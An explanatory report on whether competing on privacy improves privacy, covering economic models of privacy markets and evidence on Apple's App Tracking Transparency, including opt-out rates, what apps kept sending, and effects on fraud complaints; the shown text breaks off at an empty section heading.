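# Does Competing on Privacy Improve Privacy? Evidence from Phones, Messaging and Browsers, and What It Suggests for AI Safety

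## What competing on privacy means and when it should work

Companies compete on privacy when they offer better protection of personal data as a reason to choose their product over a rival's. Apple has made privacy central to its brand, WhatsApp has advertised its private messaging, and the search engine DuckDuckGo presents itself as a more private alternative to Google. Each makes a privacy claim, meaning a statement to buyers about how the company protects their data. The claim may be a slogan, a legal policy, an app store label or a phone setting. People who choose these products may or may not end up better protected. The same question applies to artificial intelligence, where some developers now sell safety in much the same way.

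A privacy claim can succeed or fail at four levels:

1. The company makes the claim.
2. The product does what the company claimed.
3. Less data about people reaches other parties.
4. Fewer people come to harm through the misuse of their data.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An app can stop reading a phone's advertising number, as its maker promised, and still recognise the phone by other means, so advertisers receive as much data as before. Data flows can also shrink while fraud continues, since a swindler may need little more than a name and a phone number. Reduced data flows and reduced harm are privacy outcomes because they describe what happens to users, rather than what the company said or built. Harm is the hardest to measure, because people whose details leak rarely learn which company leaked them. The same four levels apply to a phone's tracking prompt,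 an encrypted messenger, a browser and an AI assistant.

### How personal data travels

Many privacy claims are about tracking, which means linking a person's activity across different companies' apps or websites. Suppose someone reads about back pain in a news app and then opens a shopping app. Neither company learns much on its own, but an advertising firm with code in both apps can link the two records if it can tell they came from the same phone.

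The advertising identifier, called IDFA on iPhones, is a number that the phone gives to apps so that advertisers can easily recognise the same device in different apps. Since April 2021 Apple has enforced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), a rule that apps must ask permission before tracking users. A company without the number can try fingerprinting, which is recognising a device by its combination of ordinary traits, such as model, language and network address. Millions of phones share any one of these traits, but few share all of them. Users can reset or withhold the identifier, but they can't easily hide these traits because apps and websites use many of them to work properly.

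First-party data is data a company collects from people using its own product, such as a shop's record of purchases or a search engine's record of searches. Rules against tracking mostly don't restrict it, which favours companies whose products are big enough for them to learn a lot about their users without data from other companies.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company carrying it cannot, because the keys are stored on the users' devices. The company can usually still see metadata, which is data about a message other than its content, such as who wrote to whom and when. Metadata alone can reveal a good deal about someone, such as that they have been calling a cancer clinic.

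A default is the setting a user has without choosing, and an opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on. A company can advertise a protection the same way whether it is on by default or opt-in. But most people leave settings as they find them, so protection that is on by default reaches nearly everyone who owns the product, while opt-in protection reaches the few who look for it.

### The case for competition

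Competition could improve privacy in two steps. Buyers who care about their data move to the product that protects it, and rivals who lose those buyers copy the protection. The second step matters more, because it extends the benefit to people who never thought about privacy.

Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, for why this should happen without any push from government (Cooper 2023, *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*). The company with the best data practices has a reason to advertise them. Once it does, buyers suspect the companies that keep quiet, so the next best advertises too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Buyers can then compare companies' data practices, and companies start to compete on them. Cooper gives the example of breakfast cereal. When American regulators let firms advertise the health benefits of fibre, people ate more high-fibre cereal and manufacturers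 brought out new ones.

Companies have competed on privacy only to a limited extent. Cooper searched three databases of television and digital advertisements and found only a handful that mentioned privacy. There are signs of competition, however, in markets where users have the most to lose. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, compared 249 policies from seven kinds of online service. Adult sites gave the clearest notice of their practices, in policies 40 percent shorter than average, and limited their sharing of personal details. Cloud-computing companies promised stronger security than other services. We would expect both patterns if companies were responding to their customers' worries. But the comparison covers only what companies wrote in their policies, so it doesn't show whether they kept to them.

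Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, models sellers who compete on quality at a fixed price while buyers see only a noisy signal of each seller's quality. Buyers choose the seller whose signal looks best. In a crowded market, a seller who skimps on quality is less likely to look best, so skimping is less profitable and buyers can be more trusting. With enough sellers, quality rises. But if the signal is too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers there are.

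Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane (2015), in *Competing with Privacy*, remove the signal problem altogether. In their model users know exactly what each company does with their data, and companies cannot go back on their word. Companies earn money from prices and from "disclosure", which covers any profitable use of personal data, including ad targeting inside the company's own service. A user's benefit is

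*u = v · y · (1 − y − d) − p*

where *v* is how much the user values the service, *y* is how much information the user hands over, *d* is the company's level of disclosure and *p* is the price. Handing over information improves the service up to a point, and disclosure spoils it. The user's best choice is *y* = (1 − *d*)/2, so people tell less to a company that discloses more.

When some users have low valuations, a single company charges a price and also discloses a moderate amount of user data. If a second company enters, the two split the market. One keeps disclosure low and usually charges for the service. The other discloses slightly more than the monopolist did and pays users to join, much as an ad-funded service subsidises its users. Competition adds a private option that a monopolist would not have offered. The table applies the model's formulas to two cases, both with an average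 valuation of 0.7. Users' valuations differ a lot in one case and are nearly the same in the other. Amounts are per user, in the model's units.

| Users' valuations | Companies | Data collected | Data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | one | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | two | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | one | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | two | 0.39 | 0.09 |

In this model, a second company cuts disclosure by about 40 percent when users differ. When users are nearly alike, the companies can hardly differentiate their products and so compete harder, yet disclosure falls by only about a tenth. This is because companies can compete through prices as easily as through privacy. If users will not pay much for the service, data revenue is worth more to a company than price revenue, so the company keeps the data revenue and users benefit from the competition through bigger subsidies.

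The "collected" column shows that competition increases the total amount of data companies hold, even as it reduces what they do with it, because users confide more in a company that discloses less. This is harmless in the model, where promises are binding, but in practice a thief, a court or a new owner may be able to get the data.

### When buyers cannot check

Real buyers rarely know what a company does with their data. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can shut down a market. Suppose cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth 1 or less. Those average 0.5 in quality,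 so buyers value the average one at 0.75 and nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the better of the remaining cars, and the average drops again. No price works, so no cars are sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off. Akerlof concluded that dishonest sellers harm both the customers they cheat and the honest sellers they drive out of business.

A car buyer eventually learns whether the car is good, but someone who picks an app because its maker promises not to sell data may use it for ten years without learning whether the company kept its promise. Economists call such a product a credence good, one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). Organic food is a standard example, since it may look and taste like any other food. Cooper puts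 privacy in the same class and adds that hearing no bad news about a company is weak evidence that it keeps its word.

Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar (2003), in *Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies*, applied the lemons argument to websites whose privacy practices visitors can check with some effort. In their model, a visitor gains *B* from using a site, loses *V* if the site sells their data, and spends effort *T* if they check, for instance by reading the policy. A visitor who checks gets *B* − *T* from a site that respects privacy, and leaves any other site having lost *T*. A visitor who does not check gets *B* from a site that respects privacy and *B* − *V* from one that sells data. The site makes the most by selling the data of visitors who don't check, and makes nothing from those who check and leave.

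The result is a cycle. If every site respects privacy, checking is wasted effort, so visitors stop and selling data becomes profitable. Once enough sites sell, visitors start checking again and the sites reform. Vila and colleagues conclude that there is no stable state in which all companies respect privacy. The two sides might instead settle at a point where some sites cheat and some visitors check, with the share of cheating sites equal to *T*/(*V* − *B*). If a violation costs a visitor $12 more than the site is worth and checking takes $3 of effort, a quarter of sites cheat. If sites write policies so obscure that checking takes $6 of effort, half of them do. Vila and colleagues point out that companies partly control how much effort checking takes, which keeps even the mixed outcome from being stable.

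The formula also implies that if the harm is smaller than the benefit plus the cost of checking, nobody ever checks and every site sells data. That may describe many free services. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) also describes the web as a lemons market. A couple of search engines advertise that they collect no user data, but website publishers rarely compete on privacy, and the scholar Joseph Turow concluded from interviews with people in online marketing that competition pushes firms towards more invasive practices.

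### A worked example

Suppose users value real protection at $10 a year. Many companies claim to offer it, but only one in four does, and users cannot tell which. A user who pays for the claim has a one-in-four chance of getting protection worth $10, so the claim is worth at most $2.50. (Users might pay a fee, buy a more expensive phone, or stay with an app they would otherwise leave.) Protecting a user costs the seller $4 a year in lost data revenue.

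An honest seller collects $2.50 per user, gives up $4, and ends the year $1.50 per user worse off than a company that made no privacy claim. A dishonest seller collects the same $2.50 and gives up nothing. Honest sellers therefore leave or quietly stop delivering what they promised. As the honest share falls below one in four, users value the claim less, until it is worth nothing. Companies may well keep advertising it, since it costs almost nothing to print. Users go without privacy that is worth $10 to them and would have cost $4 to supply.

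If an outside body, such as an auditor or a regulator, checks claims and removes enough false ones that half of those left are true, a claim is worth $5. An honest seller then collects $5, gives up $4 to protect privacy, and stays in business with a $1 profit. Honest sellers break even when 40 percent of claims are true, because a claim is then worth $4, the same as the cost of protection.

This success is still fragile, because a dishonest seller now collects $5 and keeps all of it. If cheating carries no risk, it always earns $4 more than honesty. If a cheat who gets caught loses the $5, honesty is more profitable only when the checker catches more than 80 percent of cheats. A fine can make up for a lower detection rate, but if the checker catches only one cheat in four, the fine would have to exceed $11 per user on top of the lost $5. The detection rate needed falls as trust grows. If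 nearly all claims were true and users paid close to the full $10, catching just above 40 percent of cheats would be enough without a fine.

A laboratory experiment is consistent with this. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 people play buyers and sellers in a market resembling car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. They varied four conditions, including competition between sellers, buyers' ability to recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and liability, a rule that sellers must supply a good that solves the buyer's problem. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied inadequate goods. Letting buyers recognise sellers also made little difference. Most users of a privacy product have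 less information than these buyers, who could see afterwards whether their problem was solved.

All this assumes that people value protection enough to cover its cost. If users valued a service at $3 and it cost $4 to provide, auditing would not make it viable, and its absence would not be a market failure. Cooper stresses that weak demand and a lemons market look the same from outside, since few companies advertise privacy in either case. The studies Cooper reviews mostly find that people will pay only small sums for privacy. DuckDuckGo raised its advertising spending by more than 80 percent in recent years while its share of American searches stayed near 2.5 percent. This could mean that people do not care about privacy, do not believe the advertisements, or simply prefer Google's results. Companies may also have other reasons not to advertise protection. For example, a card issuer that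 promotes its defences against hackers may mostly remind customers that cards can be hacked.

### People outside the sale

Even with honest sellers and well-informed buyers, externalities would remain a problem. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and privacy decisions create them because data about one person is often data about others too.

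Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, describes a retailer that shares customer data with an insurer. Customers value an insurance policy at either 3 or 1. The insurer charges a customer 3 if it thinks the chance that they value the policy at 3 is above one third, and otherwise charges 1. When the retailer shares what it knows about one shopper, the insurer revises its estimates for everyone who resembles that shopper. If its estimate for a similar person rises from 30 to 40 percent, that person's price rises from 1 to 3, though they may never have shopped at the retailer. The same process can also lower a stranger's price. Neither effect occurs under perfect competition among insurers, because prices then no longer depend on what sellers guess about a customer. Sun also cites a 2022 result by Acemoglu and colleagues that platforms gather too much data because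 individuals don't consider how much their own data reveals about other people.

Protection also has spillovers, so people buy too little of it. Suppose an encrypted messenger costs $4 a year to provide, and is worth $3 a year to the person who installs it and another $3 to the friends whose messages it also protects. Its total value of $6 exceeds its cost, but the person installing it will pay only $3. No company can cover its costs by selling it, even if the company is honest and buyers can easily check its claims.

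## Apple's tracking prompt: what it changed in data collection

Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule took effect worldwide on 26 April 2021, with version 14.5 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Because it took effect on a single date, researchers can compare what apps collected before and after it. They can also compare iPhones with Android phones, which had no such rule.

Apple's launch video called App Tracking Transparency "a feature that gives you a choice," according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Video Explaining How App Tracking Transparency Works* (2021). Apple also updated its public report on how companies track people across apps and websites. According to iMore's *Apple updates its 'A Day in the Life of Your Data'*, the report opened with Steve Jobs's view that companies should ask people about their data, and then ask again.

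Taken literally, Apple promised only to let people decide whether apps could track them, not to reduce the amount of data that apps collect. Someone who taps "Ask App Not to Track" could easily expect more.

### How the prompt works

Before iOS 14.5, any app could read an adult's advertising identifier unless the phone's owner had found and turned on a setting called Limit Ad Tracking. Now an app can read the identifier only if the user agrees. Apple's *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a 2022 video for developers, explains the procedure.

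An app requests permission to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites" by calling an iOS function that displays a standard alert. Below the request is the developer's one-sentence explanation, and if the developer leaves it out, the app crashes when it tries to show the alert. iOS shows the alert only once unless the user deletes and reinstalls the app, but users can change their answer in the settings. Each app needs its own permission, even when one company owns several, and apps may not withhold features from people who refuse.

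Developers control when the tracking prompt appears. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, point out that a game can wait until the player reaches a new level. It can also first show its own screen encouraging the player to allow tracking. Apple's guidelines forbid wording that pressures or misleads people, but Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, who studied these alerts, note that developers have a financial reason to use such wording anyway.

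Users can also turn off all tracking requests with one switch. Apps cannot track users under 18 at all.

When someone refuses tracking, iOS gives the app a string of zeros instead of the identifier, and the app cannot get the real one by requesting it again or in a different way. This is the only part of ATT that iOS enforces, though Apple's rule covers much more.

### What counts as tracking

Under Apple's definition, an app tracks a user if it links data from the app with data from other companies' apps, websites or shops to target advertisements or measure their effect. Passing the user's data to a data broker, a company that sells information about people it has no direct dealings with, also counts as tracking.

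Apple's video illustrates this with an invented app for finding nearby places, called Pal About. If a user searches for waffles and Pal About later shows them a breakfast advertisement, that is not tracking, because the data never left the company. It is also not tracking if the company learns from a second app it owns that the user likes tacos, then advertises a taco truck in Pal About. Pal About does need permission if a food delivery company shares the user's email address and habit of ordering late at night, and Pal About matches the address to its own records to advertise an all-day breakfast restaurant. It still needs permission if the companies first hash the address, which means scrambling it with a fixed formula that always gives the same result for the same address.

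The matching in that last example happens on the companies' own computers, which the phone can't control. The table shows how much of the rule depends on developers complying with it.

| Practice | Apple's rule when the user refuses | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the advertising identifier | Forbidden | iOS supplies zeros |
| Matching users with another company by email address | Forbidden | Apple's rules for developers |
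| Passing data to a data broker | Forbidden | Apple's rules for developers |
| Fingerprinting | Forbidden, even if the user agrees | Apple's rules for developers |
| Combining data from one company's own apps | Allowed | Nothing |
| Sharing data to detect fraud or score credit | Allowed | Nothing |

Apple can remove an app that breaks its tracking rules, but only if it detects the violation. Developers may not know that their own apps break the rules, because much of the tracking code in apps comes from other firms. Apple holds developers responsible for that code and advises them to ask the suppliers what it does.

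The distinction between using data within one company and across several also benefits Apple. Apple sells advertisements in its App Store and says it may choose them using people's App Store searches, purchases and subscriptions, and the topics they read about in Apple News. None of this requires the prompt. NDTV quotes Apple's Erik Neuenschwander as saying that Apple's own apps never show the prompt because Apple builds them so that they "don't track users". That is true under Apple's definition, but the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, defines tracking as collecting data about someone across different contexts and using it outside the context it came from. Under that definition, a single company can track people across its own services.

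Competition authorities have objected to this difference in treatment. In Germany, Apple agreed in August 2026 to change the prompt within four months of the final decision, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reports that the new German version will drop the raised-hand warning symbol and the word "tracking".

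### How many people refused

Kraft and colleagues measured how much of the iPhone audience became untrackable, using records from a firm that bids for advertising space in apps on behalf of advertisers. Whenever an app has a space to fill, the firm receives a message that, for iPhones, shows whether the advertising identifier is available. The records cover about 30 billion such spaces a day across 19 countries.

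Kraft and colleagues compared 1 to 25 April 2021, just before the prompt, with October 2021 to March 2022, when more than 90 percent of American iPhones had the new software. The trackable share of American iPhones fell from 72.6 to 17.9 percent, according to figures quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency four years ago*. The share on American Android phones stayed at about 94 percent. A difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts any change on Android from the change on iPhones, put the American fall at 56 percentage points, compared with 55 without the Android comparison. The average fall across the 19 countries was 46 points, ranging from 24 in Indonesia to about 60 in Canada.

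Their figures for the first and last days of the American data show what accounts for the drop in trackable users. In each column, the bottom row is the product of the percentages above it, apart from rounding.

| Step | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| User is an adult | 93% | 93% |
| Adult has not opted out in the phone's settings | 79% | 54% |
| App asks for permission | not required | 93% |
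| User agrees | not required | 36% |
| Trackable share | 74% | 17% |

Before the prompt, about a fifth of adults had opted out of tracking in the settings. A year later nearly half had, and almost two thirds of the others whom apps asked said no. Many of these people could have refused earlier and hadn't. Kraft and colleagues can't tell from their data whether those users didn't know about the setting, didn't think it was worth the trouble, or didn't realise what tracking could lead to. Changing the default protected far more people than offering the setting had.

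The percentages describe advertising space rather than people, so someone who plays free games all evening counts for more than someone who rarely opens an app with ads. This also helps explain why other published figures look so different. IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking* reports data from AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, showing that half of app users worldwide were consenting by 2025. If that half refers to people who saw the prompt, it leaves out everyone who had already switched off tracking requests. Replacing the 36 percent in the table's last column with 50 percent would raise the American trackable share only to about 23 percent.

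One of the three, Tim Koschella, runs an advertising company, and such companies had complained loudly about the prompt. But the firm's records come from the ordinary running of its business, and the comparison with Android makes it harder to exaggerate the damage. The exact size of the fall depends on the choice of period and method. *Economic Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework (ATT)* (2023), an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, put the American share after the prompt at 22 percent. A more important limit is that "trackable" here means only that the identifier was available, so the records can't show whether advertisers recognised the 82 percent of the audience counted as untrackable by other means.

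### What apps went on sending

In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) examined the apps themselves. They had downloaded 12,000 free apps from the British App Store for an earlier project. In October 2021 they downloaded new versions of those that developers had since updated to comply with the new rules. This gave them 1,759 pairs of old and new versions. Installation or analysis failed for 74 pairs, leaving 1,685.

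They searched the code of each version for tracking libraries, which are ready-made software that companies such as Google and Facebook supply to developers. Then they opened each app on an iPhone for 30 seconds without touching anything and recorded what it sent over the internet. They ran the old versions on a phone that allowed tracking and the new versions on a phone set to refuse it.

The share of apps that sent the advertising identifier fell from 26.0 percent in the old versions to zero in the new ones. This confirms that the technical block works, but it doesn't show how many people the block protects, because Kollnig and colleagues refused tracking themselves rather than observing users' choices.

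The tracking code barely changed. Old versions of the apps contained 3.7 tracking libraries on average and new ones 3.6, and the share with at least one rose slightly, from 86 to 88 percent. Just over half of the apps in both groups included the code needed to read the advertising identifier, but only a quarter of the new versions declared that they might ask permission to track. So about half of the developers who could once have read the identifier had not set up their apps to ask for permission. They kept the libraries, which can also report crashes, count users and send details of the phone.

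Most of those details became more common after the prompt, as these shares of apps sending each one show.

| Detail sent | Old versions | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Language and region | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Version of iOS | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| iPhone model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Mobile network | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Processor type | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| Name the owner gave the phone | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Time zone | 3.9% | 3.4% |

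A tracking company can use these details for fingerprinting, or to group people with similar phones. But developers and their suppliers also need some of them for ordinary purposes, such as finding out which iPhone model a fault affects. The table shows that plenty of data usable for fingerprinting remained available, but not how many companies used it that way.

The study also does not show that the prompt caused the increases. The new versions were released later and ran on a later version of iOS, and the study had no comparison group of apps exempt from the rule. At least one apparent increase in tracking probably has another explanation. The average number of tracking companies' internet addresses that an app contacted at launch rose from 4.0 to 4.7, but the share of apps contacting one Google address rose from 4.1 percent to 47.4 percent, probably because Google had reorganised its services.

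### The nine apps with a shared identifier

Kollnig and colleagues found apps using one replacement for the identifier. Nine apps sent information about the phone to a server belonging to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which used it to generate an identifier and sent that back. Apps on the same phone received the same identifier, so it could be used to track a user across apps, like the one Apple had just blocked. Apple's rules forbid generating an identifier this way, even if the user agrees to tracking.

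The researchers reported this to Apple on 17 November 2021. Apple promised to investigate but gave no further details. On 1 February 2022, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier. Others had switched to a new Umeng address and now encrypted the messages a second time, so the researchers could no longer read them, though the messages were about as long as before. The researchers saw no sign of the practice in about ten apps on iOS 15, the next version. Apple may have fixed it there, or the sample may have been too small to catch it.

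The count of nine apps out of 1,685, about one in 190, is a minimum. The researchers could recognise this method because the messages were readable and the same value came back to several apps. They would have found no trace of a tracking company that matched phones on its own servers without sending the result back to the app.

The short test probably also undercounts tracking. In 30 seconds without any interaction, it would miss data that an app sends only after the user signs in, accepts terms or plays a first level. This affects both versions, so it distorts the totals more than the comparison, unless developers responded to the prompt by delaying tracking. Some may have done so, since the share of apps using Facebook's library that postponed its reports of user activity rose from 6.7 to 12.5 percent.

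The sample consisted of apps that existed before the prompt and that developers still maintained, about 15 percent of the original 12,000. Each app counted equally, although most people spend most of their time in a few. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) found in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that top-ranked apps changed their use of outside code more than others did, so an average over mostly obscure apps may miss changes that reached many users.

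### Four years later

Kollnig and colleagues tested apps about six months after the prompt, when developers had had little time to adapt. Reinhold Kesler, an economist in Düsseldorf, has followed the App Store for much longer. His paper, *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, compares apps on Apple's and Google's stores to test whether developers adapted by charging users instead of advertising to them, which would also have reduced their need for data. PPC Land describes the much longer version of the study that Kesler released in July 2026.

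Kesler used automated page readers to collect details of 583,834 Apple apps and 901,182 Google apps every month from February to December 2021. The main estimates leave out apps available in both stores, because a developer who loses money on iPhones may make it up on Android, which could distort the comparison. The prompt raised the share of Apple apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000. The share selling extras inside the app rose by 0.104 points, but this figure is less reliable because Apple and Google apps were already diverging on this measure before April 2021. Both increases are tiny compared with the starting shares of 11 and 22 percent. The vast majority of developers kept their existing business models, which for free apps usually meant advertising.

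Kesler then looked at what apps told users about data collection. Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label when they release or update an app, and the label has a category for data linked to the user's identity. Among the 321,797 original Apple apps still in the store by March 2025, the share disclosing the collection of linked data rose from 10.4 to 24.1 percent, and the share disclosing any data collection rose from 16.9 to 40.9 percent. Identifiers, contact details, usage data and diagnostic reports accounted for most of the growth, while health data and other sensitive categories hardly changed.

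Privacy labels alone are not enough to conclude that apps began collecting names and email addresses to replace the advertising identifier they lost. Developers write the labels themselves, and an app that has not been updated since December 2020 may have no label, in which case it counts as disclosing nothing, however much it collects. Only a minority of apps had labels in 2021, compared with 85 percent in 2025, so disclosed collection could rise even if actual collection did not.

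A rough calculation suggests that new labels alone could account for the whole rise. If 85 percent of the survivors had labels in 2025, then the 24.1 percent that disclosed linked data made up about 28 percent of labelled apps. If that share was also 28 percent in 2021, the early figure of 10.4 percent implies that 37 percent of apps had labels then, which fits the description "a minority". The figures for any data collection imply nearly the same coverage, 35 percent.

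The mix of data also changed little. Among apps that disclosed collecting any data, 62 percent disclosed data linked to users at the start and 59 percent did in 2025. A general switch from anonymous to identifiable data should have raised that share.

Some of the growth may still have been real. The first apps to get labels were those whose developers updated them often. These are probably the more commercial apps, which collect more data, while apps labelled later probably collect less. If so, the rate among labelled apps should have fallen as the later apps joined, and a steady rate would mean that some apps had started collecting more.

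Newer apps provide firmer evidence. In July 2025, 25 percent of the apps in Kesler's original panel disclosed collecting linked data, compared with 37 percent of all other apps, most of which had arrived after the prompt. New apps can't enter the store without a label, so missing labels lower only the older group's figure. If 85 percent of the older apps had labels, about 29 percent of those with labels disclosed linked data, still eight points below the other apps. The difference comes from contact details, such as names and email addresses.

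The prompt may not have caused this change. Newer apps increasingly sell subscriptions and other extras, which often involve an account and an email address. The label data cover only Apple's store, so no comparison group shows what apps would have collected without the prompt. Kesler's figures are consistent with developers replacing tracking with data they collected themselves, but can't establish that they did.

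### What took the identifier's place

Developers and advertisers had a motive to find a substitute. Kraft and colleagues found that American advertising space sold for 51 percent more when the user was trackable. *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2024) compared what apps disclosed about passing on device identifiers with what they did, and found that non-compliant apps earned at least 10 percent more from advertising. Apps that cheat therefore profit unless someone catches them, as dishonest sellers do in the lemons market.

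Digiday reported that some app owners and advertising firms worked with companies that fingerprint phones because they cared more about revenue than about Apple's rules. Apple later introduced privacy manifests, files in which developers list the internet addresses that their apps use for tracking. These make it easier for Apple to check an app, but a developer who hides fingerprinting from users can also leave it out of the file.

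Large companies had less need to break the rules, because they could learn a lot from their own products. Google's and Facebook's libraries gave each installed app a separate identifier, so the same phone looked like a different user in each app. Kollnig and colleagues argue that these companies can probably link the identifiers by comparing internet addresses, phone details and the accounts people use to sign in. The researchers did not observe this, since it would happen on the companies' servers. A firm that owns many apps can link users across them more easily, because Apple gives all of a company's apps on one phone a common number, the identifier for vendors, and allows the company to combine what they collect. This number is more useful the more apps a company owns, which gives companies a reason to buy more apps.

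Apple kept access to more data than any other company. The iPhones in the study sent Apple their serial numbers, which owners can't change, and an identifier tied to the owner's Apple account. Apple's policy is to target advertisements only at groups of at least 5,000 people with similar interests, but Apple set this limit itself and the prompt doesn't affect it.

Small tracking firms and data brokers with no popular product of their own lost the most. They had relied on the identifier to combine records from thousands of unrelated apps, and fingerprinting is a less certain way to do this. Their losses were a real gain for privacy, since such firms sell personal details and few people have heard of them. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) could therefore use the prompt to study whether restricting the trade in data protects people from fraud.

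An iPhone user who reads about back pain in a news app and then opens a shopping app can now stop both apps from using the phone's advertising number to connect the two visits. Most American users do so, either by refusing permission or by switching off requests. But if both apps contain Google's code, Google may still receive the phone's model, language and internet address from each. If the user signed in to both apps with the same email address, the two companies can also match their records directly. Apple forbids this without the user's permission, but the phone can't prevent it.

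## Apple's tracking prompt and financial fraud

Fraud is one of the few harms from leaked data that public agencies count, so it can be used to test whether the tracking prompt made iPhone users safer as well as harder to track. Bian and colleagues, three business-school economists and one at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, ran that test. In the August 2025 revision of their paper, they report that complaints about financial services fell in places with many iPhones relative to places with few.

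### How advertising data could reach a fraudster

A caller who pretends to be from your bank is more convincing if they know which bank you use and what you bought yesterday. Bian and colleagues argue that personal data is most useful to fraudsters when it is recent and easy to link. Older data is less useful because people cancel stolen cards and change passwords, and linking lets a fraudster match a name from one source to an account number from another.

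Advertising data had both qualities. Before the prompt, an app could send details of what a user did to advertising networks, data brokers and analytics firms, all labelled with the same identifier. Each firm kept its own copy, which it could resell or lose to hackers.

Data brokers have supplied criminals with personal data. A company called Ideal Financial Solutions bought the Social Security and bank account numbers of people who had applied for payday loans, then took money from their accounts without consent. Epsilon, a large broker, agreed to pay $150 million to settle criminal charges that it sold lists of vulnerable people to fraudsters running sweepstakes and psychic schemes. But as Bian and colleagues describe them, neither case depended on phone identifiers. The FTC's lawsuit against Kochava does concern location data that can tie a phone's identifier to a home address, but it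 is about what a fraudster could do with such data. Data collected by an app's advertising code could plausibly be used to steal from someone's bank account, but nobody has directly observed this happening.

### Comparing places with more and fewer iPhones

Complaint records do not show what phone the victim owned, so Bian and colleagues compared zip codes. They estimated the share of iPhones in each US zip code from the phones that visited its shops and banks before Apple introduced the prompt, using location data from the company SafeGraph. The average share was 46 percent, and half of all zip codes fell between 39 and 52 percent. They then counted complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from about 22,000 zip codes between January 2019 and June 2022.

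Their difference-in-differences model is

*complaints per 1,000 residents = exp(a + c + β × iPhone share × after)*

where *a* is a constant for each zip code, *c* is a constant for each county in each month, and *after* is 1 from May 2021 and 0 before. The first constant accounts for places where people always complain more. The second accounts for anything that affects a whole county at once, such as a local wave of scams. What remains is a comparison between zip codes in the same county.

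The estimate of *β* is −0.621, so ten percentage points more iPhone users multiplies complaints by about exp(−0.0621), or 0.94. Bian and colleagues report this as a 6.1 percent reduction. Suppose two zip codes in one county each had 100 complaints before the prompt, and the one with fewer iPhone users later had 150. If the other has ten points more iPhone users, the model predicts about 141 complaints there. Complaints rise in both, so the effect need not show up in national totals.

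The two kinds of area followed similar trends before the prompt and began to diverge within two months of it. A gap could appear that soon because people often discover fraud quickly. In a 2021 national survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims noticed within a day and another 33 percent within a month.

### From percentages to dollars

Some iPhone users allow tracking. Bian and colleagues use a refusal rate of 83 percent, so ten points more iPhone users means 8.3 points more people refusing tracking. Dividing the 6.1 percent reduction in complaints by 0.83 gives a 7.3 percent reduction for every ten points more people who refuse.

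This scaling probably understates the effect of each new refusal, because the 83 percent includes people whom apps could not track even before the prompt. Kraft and colleagues found that the trackable share of the American iPhone audience fell by about 55 percentage points. Dividing by 0.55 instead of 0.83 gives 11 percent.

For money, Bian and colleagues turned to the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network, which pools complaints from many agencies and companies. There, ten points more iPhone users went with 1.1 percent fewer complaints that reported a financial loss. Americans reported $6 billion of fraud losses to the network in 2021, and about half of American smartphones were iPhones, so the estimated yearly saving is

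*0.011 × (50 ÷ 10) × 0.83 × $6 billion ≈ $274 million*

The 0.83 refusal rate does not belong in this formula. The 1.1 percent already covers all iPhone users, including those who allowed tracking, so multiplying by the refusal rate discounts the effect twice. Without that factor, the saving is $330 million.

The statistical uncertainty matters more, because the 95 percent margin of error around the 1.1 percent estimate runs from a 2.3 percent fall to a 0.2 percent rise. The same formula therefore gives anything from a saving of nearly $600 million to a small increase in losses. The calculation also assumes that dollar losses fall in proportion to complaints. They may fall faster, since complaints about losses of $1,000 or more dropped by 1.8 percent. Many victims also never report their losses.

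Fraudsters might also have switched from iPhone users to Android users, which would raise complaints in areas with few iPhones and make the comparison overstate the national benefit. Bian and colleagues point out that the effect is strongest where most phones are iPhones, whereas if fraudsters were switching between neighbours, it should be strongest where there are many Android users to target. But a fraudster with a list of phone numbers can just as easily switch to a victim in another state, which this check would miss.

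### Does fraud fall where the theory predicts?

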